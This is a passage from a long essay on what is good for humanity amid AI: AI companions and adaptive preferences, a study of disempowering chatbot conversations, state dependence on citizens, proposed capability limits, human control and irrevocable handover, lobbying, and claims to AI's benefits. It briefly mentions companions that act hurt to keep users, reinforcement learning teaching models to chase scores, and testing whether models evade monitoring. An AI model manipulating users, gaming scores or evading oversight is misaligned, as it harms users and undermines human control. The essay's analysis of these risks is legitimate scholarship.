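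The student's preference looks like sour grapes if rejection is the only reason he believes that people are overrated. The widow's preference isn't adaptive if she knows that she would enjoy human visitors and is making the best of their absence. The salesman's preference is perhaps the most worrying of the three, but Elster's account leaves it out because his friends are still within reach and he has nothing to console himself for. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's mechanism as only one kind of adaptation. A broader definition that includes preferences formed under pressure would cover the salesman.

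A preference can have a bad origin and still be good for the person who has it. Someone who fails as a concert pianist may decide that concerts are vulgar, become a teacher and have a better life. So when we find that a preference is adaptive, we have a reason not to rely on it as evidence, but we still don't know what would be better for the person. To find out, we could make the missing option available and see whether the preference lasts. If a patient classmate befriended the student and he still preferred the AI, his preference would deserve more weight.

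The British social theorist Steven Lukes wrote about people like the salesman, whose desires suit somebody else. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective way to control people is to shape what they want, so that they never complain. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) gives his definition, that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's ...". *Lukes on power* (2010) adds that people may willingly act against their most basic interests.

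Lukes used the example of Gary, Indiana, a steel town that put up with dirty air for years after a neighbouring city had passed pollution controls. US Steel hardly had to campaign against controls, because people in Gary knew how much the town depended on the company and rarely raised the subject. Arthur Bentley would have found no group demanding clean air and so no interest in it, but Lukes thought it safe to assume that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned.

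It is hard to tell what someone's real interests are when their wishes don't reveal them. Lukes looked to what people would choose if they were free of the power in question. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports the objection that this defines interests by hypothetical desires, so an outside observer decides what they are. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), discussed a fuller version, in which people's real interests are those they would form with perfect knowledge and in good conditions, without coercion or severe want. But people who accept this version, such as a monk and a nightclub owner, could still disagree widely about which conditions are good.

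We can sometimes use an experiment instead of an observer. To test whether the salesman's companion has power over him, its maker could remove the hurt messages for a month and see whether he went back to his friends. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they assigned people to colder versions, which users gradually found more engaging. Such experiments show how much of a preference depends on one feature of a product. They can't show what anyone would want without any influence, and probably no other method could either.

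### Needs and the chance to change course

We can see, without imagining ideal conditions, that Gary's dirty air was bad for people. Needs theorists reason the same way about close relationships, which Doyal and Gough thought people everywhere need for their autonomy. The question is then whether an AI companion does for people what friends do.

The widow would realistically have no one to talk to otherwise, so a companion that eases her loneliness may be clearly good for her. The salesman is giving up people who would notice if he fell ill, bring him food and tell him when he was being a fool. Unless his companion can replace all of that, he is probably worse off, however much he enjoys it. Whether the student is better off depends on whether the companion gives him the confidence to try again or leads him to give up.

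Needs theory comes closest to giving the same answer before and after a cultural change, but it gives less guidance once everyone's needs are met. If the choir and the AI music service left people equally healthy and independent, the theory would give the town no reason to prefer one to the other, although many people would feel that the choice mattered.

Another approach is to leave open which culture is best and ask whether people could still change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes effective human agency as a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, the town could choose the AI music service as long as it could go back to the choir. A legal right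 to go back would not be enough, because after forty years nobody might remember how to run a choir or what was enjoyable about singing in one.

The same goes for AI companions. If a generation grew up with AI friends who never sulked or needed anything, they might lack the patience for human ones. They would be free to give up their AI friends but poorly prepared to do so. It would help if some people continued to live without AI companions, so that others could see the alternative firsthand.

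A community could be miserable and still able to revise its culture, so this standard can't replace one based on needs. It also appeals less to people who value permanence, such as members of a religious order who have taken vows for life. Its main advantage is that it allows for error. Someone who judges that AI companions are good for the widow or bad for the salesman may be wrong, but people can correct the mistake if they can still change course.

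### What users approve of

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that people often like conversations that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations so that people didn't have to read private messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

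The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user. It could lead them to believe false things, to adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or to let the AI make decisions or write messages that ought to reflect their values. A classifier graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Overlooking a small factual error counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. In tests, more than 95% of the classifier's grades were within one level of a human's.

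Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day

Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about writing software. The classifier also found signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote, then regretted it and said it didn't sound like them. These figures miss anyone who had regrets but didn't mention them to the chatbot.

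Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. That doesn't show that these users wanted something bad for them. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, even if the classifier flags the conversation.

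A smaller group of conversations, in which users seemed to have actually taken on false beliefs, gives better evidence. These also got better ratings than average, although on Brian Barry's account they were probably against the users' interests, because false beliefs usually make it harder for people to get what they want. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their values. That result is partly a product of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. Still, we would expect both results if people's approval follows their interests only when they notice that something has gone wrong.

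Developers often train chatbots on ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm, relationship-seeking AI after a month. Sharma and colleagues tested a program that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

The study measures harm against each user's own values, so it doesn't impose a view of the good life on anyone. For the same reason, it can't detect drift in those values, the change that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. Its classifier also processes one conversation at a time, so it can't detect changes in someone's values over ten years.

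### Paternalism and the culture we started with

Telling people that they don't know their own interests has an ugly history. For more than a century, Canada put Indigenous children in residential schools, partly because officials thought they knew better than parents what was good for the children. If a theory lets experts overrule people's wishes about friendship or music, officials could use it to excuse something similar.

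The schools fail both of the more promising standards. Many children died of disease in them, and punishing children for speaking their own languages made it harder for communities to recover their culture later. A careful needs theorist would have condemned the schools, which is some reassurance, but officials who misuse a theory are rarely careful.

A better protection is to separate judging a preference from overriding it. A friend can think the salesman's companion is bad for him without wanting to confiscate it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish guidance that users have consented to from guidance that experts impose. They want people to be able to choose either an AI that supports their long-term goals or one that simply follows instructions.

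A person's consent to a product is less reassuring when the product has already shaped that person. The salesman might choose the companion that acts neediest. He could, however, set limits in advance, as some gamblers do when they ask casinos to turn them away. Governments could also regulate the company instead of the customer. For example, a rule could ban companions that act hurt when users leave, while still letting the salesman talk to a companion all day.

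The other objection is that people who worry about AI-driven culture treat the culture they grew up with as the natural one. Kulveit and colleagues describe today's systems as "fairly aligned" but offer little evidence for this. Culture served many people badly long before AI. Advertisers made smoking glamorous, and for centuries churches and schools taught women to obey their husbands. Someone who benefited from such a culture might mistake the loss of their own advantages for a loss to humanity.

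Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human societies have done abhorrent things. They claim only that some alignment exists and that AI could weaken it, so their warning can be right even if the past was bad. Even oppressive cultures needed people to carry them on, and people could sometimes refuse. Many Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet within a generation once enough of them had promised not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

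The objection does rule out using the past as the standard. Older cultures can be judged by the same two standards, needs and the ability to change course, and some do worse on both. An AI companion might be the first confidant of a woman whose family doesn't let her leave the house, and it might tell her that other women live differently. That could be an improvement by either standard, even if her whole village saw it as cultural decline.

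### Governing a change that people may welcome

If people may not notice a harmful cultural change once it has happened, that is a reason to judge changes beforehand. In June 2026, Sahoo proposed a way to do this. An index would track how much of a country's culture people still make, select and share with one another, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding priorities, which regulators would turn into rules for companies. An international body would coordinate the rules across borders. Developers would need approval before releasing any new class of cultural AI.

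Sahoo applies the scheme to an AI companion platform. An assembly might require the platform to make clear that it is artificial and to refer people to human help if they become dependent. It might also forbid designs that exploit loneliness. These sensible rules would help the salesman and take little away from the widow.

The index is less convincing. One of its four parts is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people. Suppose the widow's only human company is a nurse who visits for two hours a week, and she then starts talking to a companion for 18 hours a week. Her score falls from 100% to:

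2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 10%

She has lost no human company and may be much happier. The index measures how far humans still control culture, not whether that culture is good for people. A fall in the score would be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

Sahoo admits that a community might fairly choose a culture that scores badly, and thinks that others must respect the choice while preserving the means to reverse it. The assemblies' decisions should be reversible too, because a body that must approve each new kind of cultural AI can keep out changes that people would have welcomed. For four centuries the Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, which at various times included works by Galileo and Kant, and obedient readers never found out whether those books would have persuaded them. If an assembly's refusals lapsed after a few years unless renewed, and it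 allowed small trials in the meantime, people would have a better chance of discovering its mistakes.

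## Judging institutional choices about AI

AI companies will obey a citizens' assembly only if a government makes them. Governments have had practical reasons to listen to their citizens, and AI could remove some of those reasons.

### Why states have needed their people

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the American sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of the growth of European states to war. Rulers needed money and soldiers, and people resisted having them taken by force, so rulers often had to bargain. Subjects paid and served, and in return they gradually won parliaments, courts and public services. Some later reforms fit the same pattern. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had used millions of soldiers and factory workers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men below the previous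 voting age to fight in Vietnam.

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Tilly, think that states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need may matter more than elections do. Even dictators have to find people to staff the police. The need is weaker in "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. A government that doesn't have to tax its citizens can ignore them more easily, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

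Suppose that educating a child costs a state $100,000 and raises the tax the child will later pay by $150,000. Even a ruler who cares nothing for children gains $50,000 by paying for the schooling. If AI does the work the child would have done, the extra tax falls to almost nothing, and the child gets an education only if somebody in power wants her to have one.

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. A ruler with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would need far fewer people to cooperate, and might be able to stop such a march before it began.

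A basic income would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make this problem worse. Having lost the economic power they once held over the state as taxpayers, people would depend on it for income, which would give it economic power over them.

### Whether votes and property would be enough

The best reply is that people could keep their votes and their property after they stopped being useful. Pensioners mostly don't work or fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. Its voters already controlled the government when the money arrived, and the government saved much of the income in a public fund. Countries that have working elections before AI takes over most jobs might do equally well. People who owned shares in AI companies would also have an income that didn't depend on state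 benefits.

These examples make inevitable disempowerment hard to believe, but they don't show that votes alone are enough to prevent it. Workers and soldiers would object if a government stopped counting their retired parents' votes. Norway still needs its workers and taxes them. No country has yet kept holding elections while needing almost none of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that politicians could keep winning elections while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Property rights depend on the state enforcing them, and they do little for people who own almost nothing.

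People may lose leverage without losing any legal right. Nearly everyone would do better to secure their rights while they still have that leverage, except the few who expect to control the state's AI systems themselves.

### How far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 could help people keep some of this leverage. It argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The proposed limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, at a real cost to its business, without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. It wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει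 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on a model's "pretraining loss", which falls as the model gets better at predicting text, and partly on other tests. Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss leaves out what models gain from later reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, along with the models' scores on an index of general capability.

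| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also fears that developers would game the measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue scores in unintended ways. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and auditors who work inside the companies. This disagreement is technical, and asking what is good for humanity can't settle it.

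In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants to slow AI development because he thinks it has been advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. But he also feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, one of his proposals is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He rejects a complete stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress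 should ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Every human being has an interest in not dying in an AI disaster and in keeping some say over their own life. These universal interests count against having no limit at all, but they don't tell us where to set one. Whether a particular limit is in the common interest depends on how much safety the delay buys. Take the elderly woman who can expect to live 5 more years and the young man who can expect 50. A wait of 73 days carries about a 4% chance that she dies before it ends and a 0.4% chance that he does. Suppose that launching superintelligence without the wait would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that each of them only wants to be alive after a safe launch. The wait helps them if it reduces the risk of disaster to p, where:

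Woman: 0.96 × (1 − p) > 0.90, so p < 6.3%

Man: 0.996 × (1 − p) > 0.90, so p < 9.6%

If 73 days of safety work cut the risk to 6%, both of them would gain compared with launching at once, so the wait would be in their common interest. If it cut the risk only to 8%, he would gain and she would lose. Five such waits would add up to a year, during which she has nearly a one in five chance of dying. Even removing the risk completely wouldn't make up for that, unless weaker models produced useful medicines in the meantime. The longer delay could still be better when everyone's interests are added together, especially if people not yet born are counted.

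A delay may also hurt investors, as well as American companies if Chinese ones overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink much. If that is right, fear of China is a weaker reason to reject limits than many people think.

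A follower of Bentley might say that the companies want limits because limits suit them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company can check the original schedule, Anthropic's current products had already come out, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. But the post also reports that Anthropic's prospectus had listed the delay as a risk to investors. Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real.

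An agreement among competitors to slow down can also work like a cartel, in which every member gains and customers pay higher prices. To tell whether a safety agreement is of this kind, we have to compare how people outside the companies would fare with and without it, including people who belong to no organised group, rather than count the groups in favour. An agreement that raised prices and left the risk unchanged would fail this comparison, whatever its signatories said about humanity. If an agreement does reduce the risk, the comparison doesn't settle how strict it should be, because the woman and the man would still disagree.

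### Keeping humans in control

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for human control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

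"Humans must keep control" leaves open which humans. Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, and some governments that do have one give their citizens little say. A dictator who used AI to watch every citizen would still be a human in control. Sam Altman recognises part of this problem in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, where he warns that humanity could lose control to AI and that one person or company could use AI to impose its views on everyone else. A compact that prevented only the loss of control to AI would protect governments better than it protected the people they rule.

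Human control isn't always better for the people under it. Suppose a corrupt judge regularly gives poor farmers' land to his friends, and an AI system would decide the cases fairly. Replacing the judge with the system would help the farmers and hurt his friends. Someone who insisted on a human judge because human control serves humanity would be protecting the judge's friends. But the farmers also need a way to appeal the system's decisions and to replace it if it becomes unfair, because otherwise they would still be subject to a power they can't challenge.

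This distinction matters in an argument that began in November. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta both publicly supported keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to give up their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it perform a task such as driving a car.

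Amodei's distinction is useful, but many small tasks can together amount to governing. If an AI system drafts a law, estimates its cost and advises each legislator how to vote, those tasks together may decide the outcome. A better test, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is whether people could still change course. A city might let AI dispatch its ambulances and find that fewer people die. By this test, the city still has control if it keeps enough trained dispatchers to take over, even though paying them looks like a waste in most years.

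A claim about human interests can give a definite answer here. If a city can get nearly all the benefits of AI dispatch while keeping the ability to reverse the decision, an irrevocable handover is worse for almost everyone, including patients, taxpayers and the mayor, because it adds a danger and brings little in return. The company selling the system might prefer an irrevocable contract, but only for reasons the others don't share.

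The answer is less clear if keeping a handover reversible requires very large sacrifices, as it might with superintelligence. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz expects strong pressure towards a handover and has found no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a rule against irrevocable handovers would amount to a rule against building superintelligence until somebody finds another way. OpenAI accepts this conclusion in principle, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

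### Who writes the rules

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill*, reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required a licence for the people who evaluate AI models. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this last part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

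Anthropic had already explained why it wanted a new law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI advances much faster than Congress can act. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore settled for modest measures such as transparency laws, which he now considers inadequate. He also acknowledges that people accuse the company of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit the industry it is supposed to restrain.

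Who gains from the leaked bill depends on what we compare it with. Compared with no federal law, people in a state with no AI law would probably gain some protection, while people in a state with a stricter law might lose some. AI companies would gain from having fewer sets of rules to follow. Compared with a stronger federal bill, the public might lose and the companies might gain. So the bill isn't in the common interest compared with either alternative, although Anthropic could truthfully have told many people that it was better for them than no federal law.

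The burden of proof shows why a developer and the public may want different laws. Suppose companies propose 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. If the government has to prove the danger in court, it stops only 1 of the 5. If developers have to prove safety first, regulators stop all 5 but also delay 40 safe models. Let each dangerous release cost society $50 billion and each needless delay cost $2 billion:

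Government must prove danger: 4 × $50 billion = $200 billion

Developers must prove safety: 40 × $2 billion = $80 billion

On these invented figures, the stricter law is much better overall. If a dangerous release cost only $10 billion, the first total would fall to $40 billion and the looser law would be better. But developers might prefer the looser law in both cases, because they bear much of the cost of delays and only part of the damage from a dangerous model. Anthropic could therefore be sincere about safety and still put the burden in the wrong place.

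Public criticism may have improved its position. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline under which the government could block models it judged unsafe. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws. An outline leaves out many details a bill has to settle, so it's too early to say how much has changed.

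AI companies and safety campaigners also spent money on the US midterm elections in November. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. It names OpenAI's Chris Lehane as a force behind the effort and Greg Brockman as a major donor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Fortune that some of OpenAI's proposals, such as auditing and incident reporting, were good ideas, but he cited this lobbying as a reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that no company or oligopoly should control the basic structure of society. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* questions how decisions about AI can be democratic while AI companies put millions into political funds.

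Safety campaigners are also an interest group, and they can have corporate backers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

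Bentley could describe nearly all of this without mentioning humanity. Two sets of groups competed, one did better, and stronger laws became more likely. We can learn little from the result about whether those laws would be good for people. Most voters chose for reasons other than AI, and nobody outside the United States could vote, although American AI laws will affect them. Even a referendum on AI would have shown only what a majority of one country's voters wanted.

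We have to judge the laws by what they would do. A law under which nobody could stop a model likely to cause mass deaths would fail everyone's most basic interests, even if every organised group supported it. Anthropic's leaked bill passes that minimal test because a court could have stopped such a model. Human interests alone don't settle whether judges, a regulator or independent evaluators should make the final decision. We also need evidence about who makes the fewest mistakes, and a decision about how to weigh dangerous releases against needless delays.

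### Who has a claim to the benefits

Safety rules don't determine who gets the medicines and the money. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The instrument could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family hid it for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

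No group campaigned for the Chamberlens to share their forceps, because hardly anyone knew the forceps existed. Women who died in labour still had an interest in the forceps being shared. This is a real case of Bentley's gold under the mountain, and ignoring that interest led to deaths.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim covers technologies that transform many parts of life and could do enormous good, and they expect advanced AI to be one of them. They want people to receive goods, services or money, not just an opportunity to benefit. They support the claim with five arguments.

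One argument appeals to human rights. People have rights to things like food, health and education, and if a technology is the only way to secure these, or the best feasible way, they have a claim to it. States have the first duty to help, but if they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is able to. This is a strong argument for sending a medicine to people who will die without it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument is "capped", because it gives no claim to anyone whose basic needs are already met, and that most uses of AI aren't yet necessary for human rights.

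Their argument from beneficence has no such cap. If we can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to ourselves, we ought to do it, and sharing an advanced technology often fits that description. An obvious objection is that building AI is very expensive. They answer that the cost is small *relative* to the good it could do. Suppose a company with $50 billion could create $1 trillion of benefits for poor people by giving all of it away. The cost is only 5% of the benefit, yet it would bankrupt the company. If costs are judged relative to benefits, the principle becomes nearly as demanding as the consequentialism they were trying not to rely on. The version most people accept covers costs that are small in absolute terms, and it supports a smaller duty.

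Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a rich country. Neither child did anything to deserve this, so people with good fortune should help to make chances fairer, and technology is a powerful way to do it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people who find the inequality unfair will deny that it creates a duty. The argument also gives people a claim because of their bad luck, so it is hard to see how it covers "everyone", including the heir to a Swiss fortune.

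Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that inventors draw on a "global tree of knowledge" that people have built up over thousands of years. AI developers use this inheritance on an industrial scale, so they owe something back. Developers also depend on living contributors, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, who should all get a fair return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask whether farmers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands contribute too, and reply that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to include everyone. This reasoning is sensible for a farmer in Burundi, who may well have paid taxes or grown food for people in the supply chain. It fails for an isolated community that we know has taken no part, unless we add that all humans own the earth's resources in common.

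The last argument concerns the world economy, which rests on cooperation, has rules that countries enforce with sanctions, and shapes people's lives whether they agree or not. Many philosophers think that institutions like this have to be just. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the present ones fall far short, with 650 million people hungry, and that those who profit from the system and are able to help should use technology to repair some of the damage. The argument depends on disputed views about global justice, and it again supports the claims of poor people better than those of the rich.

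So none of the five clearly covers every human being in every case, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't claim to have one decisive proof. They call the overall case *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of sharing but other moral reasons could outweigh it. They leave the method of sharing open. Markets, subsidies, public services, free release of models, and a trust that pays out part of AI profits could all play a role, though they doubt that markets alone would be enough when two billion people have no internet access. Inventors may deserve more than others, but the case rules out a moral right to keep all the benefits. That would condemn the Chamberlens, but few AI companies claim such a right, and a company that sold its products widely and kept most of the profit might meet this standard.

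A claim to *some* benefit is also weaker than a common interest. Cheaper medicines might satisfy the radiologist's claim even if they offset only a small part of her lost wages. For AI to be in the common interest compared with not building it, someone would have to compensate her for the rest.

Giving everyone a share can also conflict with doing the most good. If a trust divided $100 billion a year equally among eight billion people, each would get $12.50. If it paid only the people who live on less than $3 a day, about one in ten, each would get $125, at least 41 days' income. The equal payment honours everyone's claim, but the targeted one would do far more for people who are hungry. The targeted payment would also rank higher under an aggregate that gave extra weight to the worst off, and the arguments from rights, luck and global justice support it too.

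Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to benefit from any right to a say in how people govern technology, although they think such a right probably exists. The two are hard to separate for someone who no longer has any work to withhold. If the trust's managers stopped her payments, she could say they had wronged her, but without a vote or a court she would have no way to make them resume the payments.
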